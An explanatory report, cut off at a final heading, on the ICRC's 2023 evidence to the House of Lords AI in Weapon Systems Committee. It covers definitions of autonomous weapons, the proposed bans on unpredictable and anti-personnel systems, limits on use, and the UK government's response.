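# The ICRC's evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee

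## The inquiry, the ICRC and the rules of war

Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some are old. Warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles can work this way, and landmines do so very crudely. For nearly a decade before 2023, states had argued about whether the existing law of war was adequate for newer kinds, especially those that run on artificial intelligence (AI), or whether a separate treaty was needed. That year a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, examined the question. At its first public session, a lawyer from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the law of war, said that states should ban two kinds of AWS and restrict all the others through new international law.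 The committee agreed with her in part, and the government did not go as far as the committee.

### The committee

A Lords select committee investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot change the law or make a minister act. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that the government has undertaken to answer reports within two months where possible. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee was a special inquiry committee, a type that takes one current topic and finishes within a year. Under UK Parliament guidance, a committee appointed to report on a single matter ceases to exist once it has reported. If the government's reply is inadequate, the committee's former members therefore have to say so as individuals in the chamber. The Liaison Committee, which allocates resources to Lords committees, sometimes follows up years later, as it did with a 2018 committee on AI.

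Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed the inquiry, and the Liaison Committee chose it as one of four from 20 proposals for 2023. The House of Lords' *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) gives the reasons. The Ministry of Defence had just announced that it would use AI everywhere from the back office to the battlefield, including in weapons, and had more than 200 AI research and development programmes under way. No legislation dealt specifically with military AI, and international talks had produced no agreement. The Liaison Committee also suggested questions for the inquiry before the new committee had any members. One, much like the ICRC's, was whether the existing law of war was sufficient for such weapons and, if not, what reform was needed at home and abroad.

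The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, in a batch of 26 motions. Hansard's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023), part of the official record of debates, gives the wording. The committee was to consider the use of AI in weapon systems, make recommendations and report by 30 November. It could appoint specialist advisers, meet outside Westminster, and send for "persons, papers and records". Witnesses usually come voluntarily, though, and a formal summons is a last resort under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*.

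The committee originally had thirteen members. Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that the chair, Lord Lisvane, sat as a crossbencher, meaning without a party, and had been Clerk of the House of Commons. Several others had experience in defence or arms control. Lord Houghton of Richmond had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, and declared that he chaired or advised six defence and security firms that use AI in their products. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had once been responsible for some defence procurement. Lord Browne of Ladyton held several arms-control posts, including vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and was an ambassador for the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity. The other members were Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Grocott, Viscount Camrose, the Bishop of Coventry and Baronesses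 Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, Doocey, Hodgson of Abinger and Symons of Vernham Dean. The attendance list for the defence minister's session on 7 September, in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), also included Lords Mitchell, Sarfraz and Triesman.

The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It also visited Cambridge and Scotland. The ICRC was one of many contributors, though it had the advantage of speaking early.

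### The ICRC and its 2021 position

The ICRC traces its work to 1863, when a permanent committee formed in Geneva to pursue two proposals by Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman. In a book about the wounded after the battle of Solferino, Dunant had called for national relief societies and an international treaty to protect wounded soldiers. The ICRC's standing today rests on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, four treaties that protect the wounded and sick, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. In these treaties, states gave the ICRC, which began as a private body, specific tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* sets out this mandate and the organisation's practice of helping to prepare new law, including bans on particular weapons.

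Anyone who calls for a new rule implies that the old ones leave a gap. Noam Lubell, a law professor who gave evidence beside the ICRC, told the committee that others could exploit such an admission for years while states negotiated. Georgia Hinds, the ICRC's legal adviser, said that this was why the ICRC rarely asks for new law, and that it had not done so lightly here. Lubell doubted that a new treaty was needed, but he granted that it "means something" when the ICRC, of all bodies, worries that the law is missing. The ICRC's usual reluctance seems to be good evidence of how seriously it takes AWS, but it does not show whether the ICRC's remedy is the correct one.

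The position dates from 12 May 2021, and Cambridge University Press published it online that November as ICRC (2021), with a background paper. It describes an AWS as a weapon that, after a person launches or activates it, triggers its own strike when its sensors find a match for a "target profile", a generalised description of a target. The concern in the reprint, ICRC (2022), is that the user therefore does not choose the specific target, or know exactly when and where the force will land. The ICRC therefore recommended that states prohibit unpredictable AWS, whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain; rule out AWS that target people; and regulate all remaining AWS through limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation of use, with human supervision throughout. Hinds's evidence in 2023 restated this position almost point for point, and the ICRC's *Autonomous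 Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) still ends by calling for an international instrument that bans some AWS and restricts others.

The ICRC's position came up in Parliament before the inquiry began. A written question on 7 November 2022, three weeks before the Liaison Committee chose its topics, asked the Ministry of Defence for its view on the ICRC's recommendation that the targeting of human beings "should be ruled out" (recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

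### The rules in question

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed forces may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. The ICRC's case relies heavily on a few IHL rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Some objects, such as an incoming missile, are military in any circumstances. Others can change status, and Hinds gave the example of a hospital that might temporarily serve as a base.

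People change status too, and faster, sometimes within a second. A soldier who has surrendered, has been captured, or is too wounded or sick to fight is *hors de combat* and protected from attack. A man aiming his rifle is a lawful target. He stops being one when he drops the rifle and raises his hands, and becomes one again if he picks it up and fires. To apply the rule, an attacker has to judge what someone intends, often from very little evidence.

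The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians, who are not its target, would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an enemy lorry is next to a block of flats, and striking it would probably kill ten residents. Ten deaths look plainly excessive if the lorry is carrying rations, but a commander might lawfully decide that they are not if it carries a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. No formula sets how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Lubell told the committee that software already estimates the expected civilian harm, while people weigh it against the military advantage.

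Hinds added that IHL is about processes as well as results. An attack that turns out to cause excessive civilian harm may still have been lawful if the commander weighed the matter in good faith on the information available and a reasonable commander would have decided the same way. The law requires this reasoning, and Hinds held that nobody can outsource it.

Another safeguard is the legal review of weapons before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence described its Article 36 reviews as iterative, with a new review when an update materially changes the weapon. A year earlier, Lubell had pointed out that some software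 changes constantly after the review, occasionally by itself, and that it is far from clear when a new review is required.

States have discussed AWS mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 these discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which had not agreed on a definition or binding rules when the Lords inquiry began.

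Meanwhile, in June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence published its own policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", alongside its Defence AI Strategy. The policy adopted five ethical principles for military AI and required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets, meaning human control whose type and timing vary with the weapon and its use. It also repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign and its members objected that the ministry had not explained how to determine what a given context required. The government considered existing IHL robust and still the best way to regulate new weapons. It therefore accepted both IHL and human control, but the ICRC disagreed with it over whether its commitments were precise enough and whether they needed to be backed by a treaty.

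### The evidence

The first public session, on 23 March 2023, was about whether AWS can comply with the rules just described, according to UK Parliament's notice *Can Autonomous Weapons be compliant with International Humanitarian Law?* (2023). Ten members attended. Hinds gave evidence by video link from Geneva, while Lubell, of the University of Essex, and Daragh Murray, a senior lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, appeared in person. Before the questions began, Lord Lisvane declared that one of his sons-in-law had done consultancy work for the ICRC, an interest he called "quite remote". Lord Clement-Jones later declared that he chaired the council of Queen Mary, Murray's employer.

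The transcript, the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), contains 14 numbered questions from a session planned to last about two hours. Hinds had attended the latest CCW talks two weeks before and seemed familiar with most of the objections. On the central issue, she was in the minority on the panel. Lubell and Murray worried less about autonomy than about AI in general, particularly AI that helps to identify targets long before anyone fires. They also thought that existing IHL contained most of the necessary rules but that detailed guidance on how to apply them was lacking. Lord Clement-Jones remarked on the difference in views during the session.

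The two academics tested the ICRC's case better than a panel of campaigners would have. They shared many of Hinds's premises, including that today's technology cannot make a proportionality judgement, but still resisted the conclusion that states need new law. Among the peers, Lord Hamilton asked what use a treaty would be against Russia, and Lord Grocott wanted real examples rather than hypotheticals.

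The transcript is labelled "corrected", and Lord Lisvane told the witnesses that they could check it for accuracy, but according to its cover note, neither members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct the record. The note looks like standard wording left over from an earlier version. Either way, the argument is easy to follow, and no important point depends on a single doubtful word.

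The call for written evidence ran from 6 March to 10 April 2023, as Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023) reported, so Hinds spoke while submissions were still coming in. The inquiry numbered them with the prefix AIW. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Elizabeth Minor (2023) argued for new law on behalf of Article 36, a non-profit organisation that shares its name with the review rule. Searches turn up no written submission from the ICRC, which leaves the transcript of 23 March as the record of what it told the committee.

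UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) dates the committee's report, "Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems" (HL Paper 16), to 1 December 2023. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* counts 36 conclusions and recommendations in it. Ministers had two months to reply, according to the committee's online summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), but took nearly three weeks longer. Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024) dates the published response, a government paper numbered CP 1023, to 21 February 2024. The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 on a motion to "take note" of it, which lets peers discuss a report without committing the House to anything in it. In Hansard's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024), Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee before it ceased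 to exist, opens the debate and goes through the government's reply point by point.

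## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lord Lisvane opened the session of 23 March by asking the witnesses how they defined autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and why it mattered. Hinds said the ICRC defines an AWS as a weapon system that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention".

### The ICRC's definition

"Without human intervention" refers only to what happens after a person activates the weapon. Its sensors then take readings of the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as possible readings. The weapon compares the readings with its target profile, which for a type of military vehicle might combine shape, radar signature, speed and direction. If they match, the weapon strikes without anyone confirming the match.

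Hinds said that most of the ICRC's legal and ethical concerns arise because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. For example, an officer might release a weapon over a valley to attack tanks that match a stored profile, expecting it to hit a column that scouts saw that morning. An hour later, it might instead hit a single tank that has broken down beside a farmhouse. The operator of a remotely piloted drone could have seen the farmhouse and held fire.

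The word "selects" is open to challenge. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that armed forces select targets in stages, using operational and legal criteria to narrow a pool of candidates, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon never automates the whole selection. The ICRC can probably accept this, because in its own account people also supply the target profile and launch the weapon. The ICRC worries about the last step, the only one the weapon performs, in which it goes from a kind of target to a particular one.

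The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by how it applies force, whether or not it uses AI. Hinds said this was because a definition tied to a technology would soon be out of date, and she noted that the UK government took the same view. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, supported this in the House of Lords session of 29 June 2023, saying that much of what she had studied as AI at university now counts as routine software.

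Nolan also argued that very simple automation can be dangerous. She recounted a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile during a training exercise. The aircraft had a basic system that switched to another firing tube if one was blocked, so the pilot fired a live missile instead. The aircraft was not an AWS, since the pilot chose to fire, but the accident happened without AI because the automated system had no way to distinguish training from combat.

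Autonomy in other functions is not enough to make a weapon an AWS. A drone does not qualify just because it steers itself, nor does a missile just because it locks on to a target someone has already picked.

The class is still very broad. Lubell saw this as a weakness of such definitions, since many of them would include radar-homing and anti-radiation missiles from the 1980s. Hinds saw no problem, because under the ICRC's scheme states would not ban a weapon merely for being an AWS. The broad definition covers everything that needs some regulation, and narrower definitions within it cover what states should prohibit, which is unpredictable AWS and anti-personnel AWS. This avoids arguments about whether a weapon is sophisticated enough to count, but it also means that "autonomous weapon", a phrase that alarms many people, covers equipment that navies have used for decades without much controversy.

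### The committee's definitions and four weapons

The committee agreed with the ICRC that the UK needed a definition, but it wrote its own. It concluded that the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to form meaningful policy and to engage fully in international discussions (conclusion 4, paragraph 53 of the report). Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on technology, and the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not do the same.

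In Conclusion 5 (paragraph 54), the committee urged the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". "Fully" autonomous weapon systems are those that, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. "Partially" autonomous ones have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target. The committee wanted two definitions because autonomy lies on a spectrum and may be present in some functions but not others. In March, Lubell had made nearly the same observation to argue against defining AWS at all.

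The committee's wording can be applied to four examples from the evidence, although its recommendation did not include a list of weapons sorted under these headings.

| Weapon | ICRC's definition | Committee's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | AWS, of a rudimentary kind | Probably fully autonomous, possibly neither |
| Warship's air defence system | AWS when in automatic mode | Fully autonomous, or partially if "lethal force" excludes shooting down missiles |
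| Loitering munition with an autonomous mode | AWS when in that mode | Fully autonomous, even while a person steers it |
| Decision-support system | Not an AWS | Possibly partially autonomous |

A landmine kills without further action by the person who laid it. Whether it "identifies" a target is debatable, because it may only react to weight. If it doesn't identify a target, it is not fully autonomous, and it is hardly even partially autonomous, since it makes practically no decisions. (Lubell was uncomfortable saying that even AI-driven weapons decide anything, and preferred to say that they execute a function.) Under the ICRC's wording, this difficulty does not arise, because weight counts as another sensor reading.

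The warship example is Phalanx, a gun system that protects most major Royal Navy ships. In the April 2024 debate (Hansard, 2024), Lord Hamilton said that crews can run it manually or fully automatically, and that he would be surprised if they were not using it as an AWS against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A missile has nobody on board, so whether Phalanx counts as fully autonomous under the committee's definition depends on what "lethal force" means. If it means force capable of killing, Phalanx counts, and the UK already has a type of weapon that ministers say it does not possess.

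A loitering munition waits over an area, then dives at a target and explodes. The committee's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a munition with an autonomous mode counts even if a soldier steers it on every flight. Hinds was more interested in how armed forces use the weapon, which she admitted is difficult to find out. There were signs that such munitions were hitting people in current conflicts, but it was unclear whether they were in autonomous mode. A test of capability is easier to apply to a design than a test of use, but it includes weapons that nobody uses autonomously.

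The ICRC does not count decision-support software as an autonomous weapon, because the software may pick out possible targets for a commander but does not attack them. The committee's "partially" autonomous category might include it, because identification and classification are on the list of critical functions. That depends on whether software that cannot fire is part of a "weapon system".

In March, Hinds had warned that terms such as "fully autonomous" can be defined so narrowly that rules based on them have no meaningful effect. The UK's earlier definition did this by requiring a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, placed AWS in the realm of science fiction. Lubell recalled that the US and the UK had at times been talking about the same systems when the US said it used them under human supervision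 and the UK said it would never have them.

The committee's wording mostly avoids this problem. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it can complete an attack alone, as some existing weapons can, whether or not it understands anything. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which is very similar but expressly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. The committee added no such clause, so a ministry could try to argue that a supervised gun is not "fully" autonomous, though the word "can" weakens that argument. The "partially" autonomous category is too broad, because "varying degrees" sets no minimum and a great many modern weapons have some automation in one of the listed functions.

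### Autonomy or AI

Lubell and Murray thought that definitions like the ICRC's focused on the wrong place. Murray divided the targeting cycle into identifying, selecting and engaging a target. For example, AI could use intelligence to identify someone as a member of an armed group, officers could add that person to a target list, and an ordinary fighter jet could carry out the strike. No weapon in this chain is autonomous, but if the identification was wrong, the mistake happened before any pilot took off. Murray pointed out that such identifications are probabilistic inferences from correlations.

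Lubell extended the concern to AI analysis that might inform a decision to go to war. He wanted to clarify how the law applies to every system, whatever its label. He also pointed out that the committee's title referred to AI in weapon systems, not to autonomous weapon systems, and said he hoped this wording was deliberate.

Hinds replied that decision-support systems raise different legal questions. They inform targeting but do not take over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A person still chooses the particular target and is responsible for that choice, whereas the user of an AWS may never know the particular target. She accepted that such software could give commanders a better picture of the situation if they allowed for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* also lists decision-support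 systems and autonomous weapons as separate uses of military AI.

The distinction is sound in law but can be very slight in practice. Lord Fairfax had asked about a system that recommends a strike for a human to approve. A year later, Baroness Hodgson told the House of reports that Israel's Lavender system had quickly identified thousands of targets in Gaza, with 20 seconds spent considering each. On the ICRC's definition, a system that only recommends targets is not an AWS, however brief the human check. Training people about automation bias may not help much. Nolan told the committee that she was well aware of the bias, yet had put a bug into her code the week before by accepting a bad suggestion from ChatGPT.

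Lubell and Murray therefore seem right that a treaty confined to AWS would miss some of the most important military uses of AI. That is a reason to have rules for decision-support systems too, but not to abandon the ICRC's definition, because a hurried human check needs a different remedy from no human check at all. Diplomats have not yet settled where decision-support software belongs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, studied how it fits into international talks that have dealt mainly with AWS and, more recently, with military AI in general (SIPRI 2025).

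### The government's refusal

The Ministry of Defence told the committee that it was cautious about definitions because the terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". It also said that a narrow definition might become outdated quickly and hinder international discussions. According to UK Parliament's online summary of the report, the committee was surprised that the UK had no definition.

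In February 2024 the government rejected conclusions 4 and 5. It respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt an official or operative definition "at this time" (UK Government response, paragraph 8). Its main reason was that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems (paragraph 9). It considered this a threat to UK defence interests, particularly after Russia's action in Ukraine, though it did not accuse the committee of intending it.

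In paragraph 10 the government made a more technical objection, that the committee's definitions describe what a system might do at one point in its life and leave out the controls that apply at others. A ban using these definitions could therefore cover a weapon that has the potential to act autonomously but never does because its controls prevent it. In paragraph 11 the government said that it preferred to consider human control over the whole life of a system, and that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain legitimate research while themselves ignoring the rules.

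The government was right that Hinds wanted a baseline definition on which states could build new rules. But under the ICRC's plan most existing AWS would remain lawful, including systems like Phalanx, so the definition would not lead to a ban as directly as the government's response implies. The technical objection is stronger, as the loitering munition shows, but it applies only to the word "can". The government could have proposed a definition that covered a weapon only when it was operating autonomously.

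The UK government had also moved partway towards a definition abroad. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, told the committee in June 2023 that the UK had put its name to draft articles the month before. Their introductory statement described AWS in language similar to that of the US and the ICRC, though heavily hedged, and Enemark thought the government might be moving closer to its allies. Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in the same session that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions, because states work them out during the talks. If so, withholding a definition would do little to prevent a treaty.

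When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lord Lisvane said he was "not convinced" by the government's reasons for not adopting a definition. He believed that a future-proof definition was possible and would make the UK more influential in international talks. Lord Browne spent most of his speech on the lack of a definition. He said that making policy without one was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and whose existence was only a rumour, and that even a provisional definition would reveal the government's current thinking.

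Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, was "relaxed" about the ministry's reluctance, because a definition might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated. In the government's response, ministers had nearly the opposite concern, that a definition would cover too much. A broad, functional definition like the ICRC's addresses Attlee's concern fairly well but would add to the ministers'.

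The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, said that IHL already governed autonomous weapons, so defining them would not strengthen their lawful use. He added that states that disregarded the law could use a definition to restrict those that obeyed it. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, thought that the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with partners and industry harder, and asked whether the minister would consider an agreed framework instead. Minto did not take up the suggestion in his speech.

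### The wording since 2024

Labour took office in July 2024, but no official UK definition of AWS appears to have followed. When an MP asked in June 2025 about preventing harm from autonomous capabilities, Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, stressed compliance with IHL, according to Westminster Brief. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. The ministry is evidently willing to define autonomy in this context, where nobody is proposing a ban. techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) quotes the ministry's description of autonomous systems as ones that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making". That description would cover an uncrewed minehunting boat as well as a weapon, and it doesn't specify who or what chooses a target.

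The ICRC has changed its wording only slightly. In 2021 it wrote that AWS "select and apply force to targets". The 2025 paper uses "select and engage", the more common military phrase, and explains that to engage means to apply force. The March 2026 edition, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, keeps this wording in the main text, but a new summary describes weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage" targets without further human intervention. The summary's wording is closer to the American wording and to the committee's. It also reintroduces the problem of loitering munitions, which are AWS under the summary even when a person is steering them, but arguably not under the main text.

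Lubell had doubts about definitions, but he told the committee that a treaty on a particular category of weapons "absolutely" has to define them. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that states agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement on lethal AWS. The UK may therefore have to negotiate a definition, though it has declined to adopt one at home.

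## The proposed bans, the limits on use and human control

The ICRC proposes two bans and limits on all other AWS. Hinds explained why at the House of Lords session in March 2023, when Lord Clement-Jones asked for specific rules.

### Unpredictable weapons

IHL requires an attacker to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and to limit its effects. Hinds argued that nobody can do this with an unpredictable AWS. Her main concern was machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Even its developers may not know why it identified a particular object as a tank, which is often called the black box problem. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a weapon may have changed since testers approved it. Swarms of drones that react to one another could develop behaviour that nobody programmed. Hinds said that people were still piloting swarms remotely,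 and the ban was meant mostly for future weapons.

Lubell questioned whether predictability was the right test. He described a loitering weapon that searches an area for radar signals. Its user does not know which radar it will attack, or when, or whether it will find nothing and destroy itself. If it can only strike a lawful target or self-destruct, Lubell said, it is arguably unpredictable but reliable. A weapon that attacked without any limit on its targets would be unlawful under existing rules.

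Hinds did not address this example directly, but the ICRC's proposed ban would probably not cover Lubell's weapon. In its 2021 background paper, the ICRC accepted that every AWS is unpredictable to some degree. In its current paper, it asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A user who knows that Lubell's weapon will attack only military radars can probably do this. But the ICRC has not said how much certainty is reasonable, which would make a ban hard to apply.

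Reliability does not avoid the problem either, because knowing that a weapon can do only lawful things requires predicting how it will behave in conditions that the testers never tried, including enemy jamming and decoys. In conclusion 8, the committee said that only systems with sufficient "reliability and predictability" should enter use, but admitted that it may be impossible to test for every scenario.

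In October 2025 the ICRC argued its case more forcefully, comparing the use of an unpredictable AWS to "blind firing". It also explained why the ban should cover uses as well as designs. The same weapon may be predictable at sea but unpredictable near a road. An officer who activates it there without knowing what else might trigger a strike is making an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon itself is lawful.

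### Weapons that target people

Hinds's legal argument for the second ban was that a person's protection depends on context, causation and intention, which algorithms are poor at recognising. The ICRC's 2025 paper gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but if he is helping the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A sensor might register the same movements in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

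Lubell agreed that most machines in 2023 could not distinguish a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, or a wounded man slumped over his rifle from a sniper. But he called this a technological problem rather than a legal one. He argued that existing law forbids using a weapon that cannot make these distinctions in situations where they matter. The legal objection would disappear if engineers solved the problem. He made the same argument about proportionality.

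Legal and software experts told a later session that AI would probably never be able to interpret the complexities of combat, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. They may be right, but a forecast about AI from 2023 is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

The ICRC's better reply is that IHL makes people responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful. The user of an anti-personnel AWS has to make that judgement when activating it, before knowing who will trigger it. Lubell could answer that the user need only judge how well the weapon distinguishes lawful targets from protected people. The legal dispute is largely about whether that is enough, or whether a human has to consider each person attacked.

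Hinds also raised an ethical objection that better technology cannot resolve. She considered it objectionable to remove human agency from a decision to kill, even if the person killed is a legitimate combatant. The ICRC had met with ethicists and other experts in 2017, and its report on the meeting identified concerns about human agency, moral responsibility and dignity. In 2021 the ICRC added that people sometimes choose not to use force even when the law allows it, and that a machine process removes this possibility of restraint.

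Lubell accepted that ethical concerns were a valid reason to make new law, but said doing so would be "a choice". He was also uneasy about treating the military separately when AI in cars, traffic management and hospitals would affect many more lives. Lord Browne replied that defence was special because the state trains people to use lethal force.

The ethical argument does not fit the proposed ban very well. Under the ICRC's proposal, an AWS could still attack tanks, fighter jets and warships, which usually have people inside. The ICRC recognises that its ethical concerns extend to any AWS that endangers people, though they are most acute when people are the direct target. But if a machine process should not determine who dies, it is hard to see why it may do so when the victim is in a tank. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a tank's military character is much more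 stable than a person's status.

The 2025 paper adds a legal argument that applies even on a battlefield with no civilians. IHL forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel AWS could violate this rule if they cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds, particularly if a commander uses them in swarms. This argument is useful, but it too depends on what the machines can recognise.

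The UK has never said whether it accepts this ban. In reply to the written question of November 2022, Baroness Goldie said the ministry would keep working with the ICRC and others as it developed its AI policy, according to Parallel Parliament's record. She also said that systems designed to identify people as targets based only on biometrics and perceived gender, race and age were "very unlikely" to comply with IHL. Her statement doesn't cover systems that identify people by their uniforms, weapons or behaviour, which are more plausible military designs.

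The committee does not call for a ban on anti-personnel AWS in any of its 36 conclusions and recommendations, which the UK Government reprinted in its response. It calls for a prohibition in only two of them. Recommendation 19 concerns AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In recommendation 25, the committee says that AWS that do not comply with IHL should be prohibited, and describes retaining "human moral agency" as central. If the ICRC is right that armed forces could hardly ever use anti-personnel AWS lawfully, recommendation 25 might cover most of them, but the committee does not draw that conclusion there.

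### Limits on everything else

For all other AWS, Hinds proposed four kinds of limit, modelled on what armed forces already do:

- **Targets.** AWS should attack only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC points out that a weapon looking for a type of submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, whereas one looking for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed might hit a family fleeing in a similar truck.
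- **Duration, area and scale.** The longer a weapon operates, the further it ranges and the more strikes it can make, the more likely it is that circumstances will change after launch.
- **Situations.** Armed forces should use AWS only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, such as on the high seas away from shipping lanes or inside a fenced military compound.
- **Supervision.** A person should be able to watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time.

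The ICRC's recent work explains how these limits are related. It treats an attack by an AWS as beginning when a person activates the weapon, although lawyers disagree about this. At that moment, the commander must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. A commander can manage this for a gun guarding a ship for ten minutes on an empty sea, but there are far too many possibilities to consider for a drone hunting vehicles around a town for six hours.

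Proportionality is especially difficult to judge under this approach, because the commander must foresee the military advantage as well as the civilian harm. If several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an enemy's air defences, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the operation. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments, and the commander may not know in advance what any of them will hit.

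The ICRC has relaxed its position on supervision slightly. In 2023 Hinds said a weapon's ability to deactivate itself was not enough, and a human had to be able to intervene. The ICRC now asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", with a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where supervision is not feasible. This seems to allow a weapon like Lubell's loitering weapon. But the ICRC says these mechanisms do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person stop a strike on civilians, the commander may have to use that one.

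The limit on situations would probably restrict armed forces the most. It would keep AWS out of inhabited towns and cities, where much modern fighting happens, even if the target was a tank and a person was supervising the weapon.

### Would machines obey the law better?

Some peers suspected these rules would do harm by keeping a better weapon off the battlefield. Lord Fairfax compared AWS to self-driving cars, which people may expect to be perfectly safe even if they already crash less often than human drivers. Murray thought a well-designed system could do better than a person in some situations, because it can consider more information and does not suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge. Lord Houghton said that battlefields were full of flawed human decisions, and that it was far better to let a machine act when time was short and there was no risk to bystanders.

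Hinds replied that speed is a military advantage but can make compliance worse. IHL requires attackers to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which they cannot do if it happens faster than they can think. She also said the claim that machines would be calmer and more careful lacked evidence. People who make it tend to compare a bad human decision with a hypothetical machine that gets everything right. In 2021 the ICRC had suggested a fairer comparison, between people using ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people using AWS against targets they do not specifically choose.

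Hinds was also sceptical about precision. Guidance systems such as GPS or lasers can land a weapon within a metre of its aim point, but remotely piloted weapons can have these too. Even with accurate guidance, an AWS could hit the wrong lorry. Hinds thought that AWS were by definition less precise in choosing targets, because the user specifies only a category.

Lubell added that even real precision does not always spare civilians. A precise weapon can make it lawful to attack a target that would previously have involved too much civilian harm, so the few people nearby suffer from a strike that would not otherwise have happened. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Computer Weekly for its article *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session* that the convenience of drones had similarly made it easier to resort to force.

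Lord Grocott asked for examples of AWS improving compliance with IHL. "I honestly cannot give you any within our definition," Hinds said. She said she could give many examples of military advantage, including ships' air defences, which as far as the ICRC knew were generally operating within the law. Murray suggested software that models the likely effects of a strike on a building, but this is decision support, not an AWS. Lubell said that better compliance was certainly possible, and that anyone who defines these weapons by the unlawful things they do will find no good examples.

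Lubell's criticism does not really apply to the ICRC's definition, which is neutral about whether a weapon is lawful. Hinds's answer undermines confident claims that AWS will make war more humane. But she also offered no data showing that AWS do worse than people, and the ICRC's case rests mostly on reasoning about how the weapons work. In recommendation 14, the committee responded sensibly to this lack of evidence by asking the government to compare AWS with human-operated systems, including the mistakes people make. The government replied that it would research where AI outperforms people, but that its priority was to get the best out of humans and machines working together.

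### Who answers for a mistake

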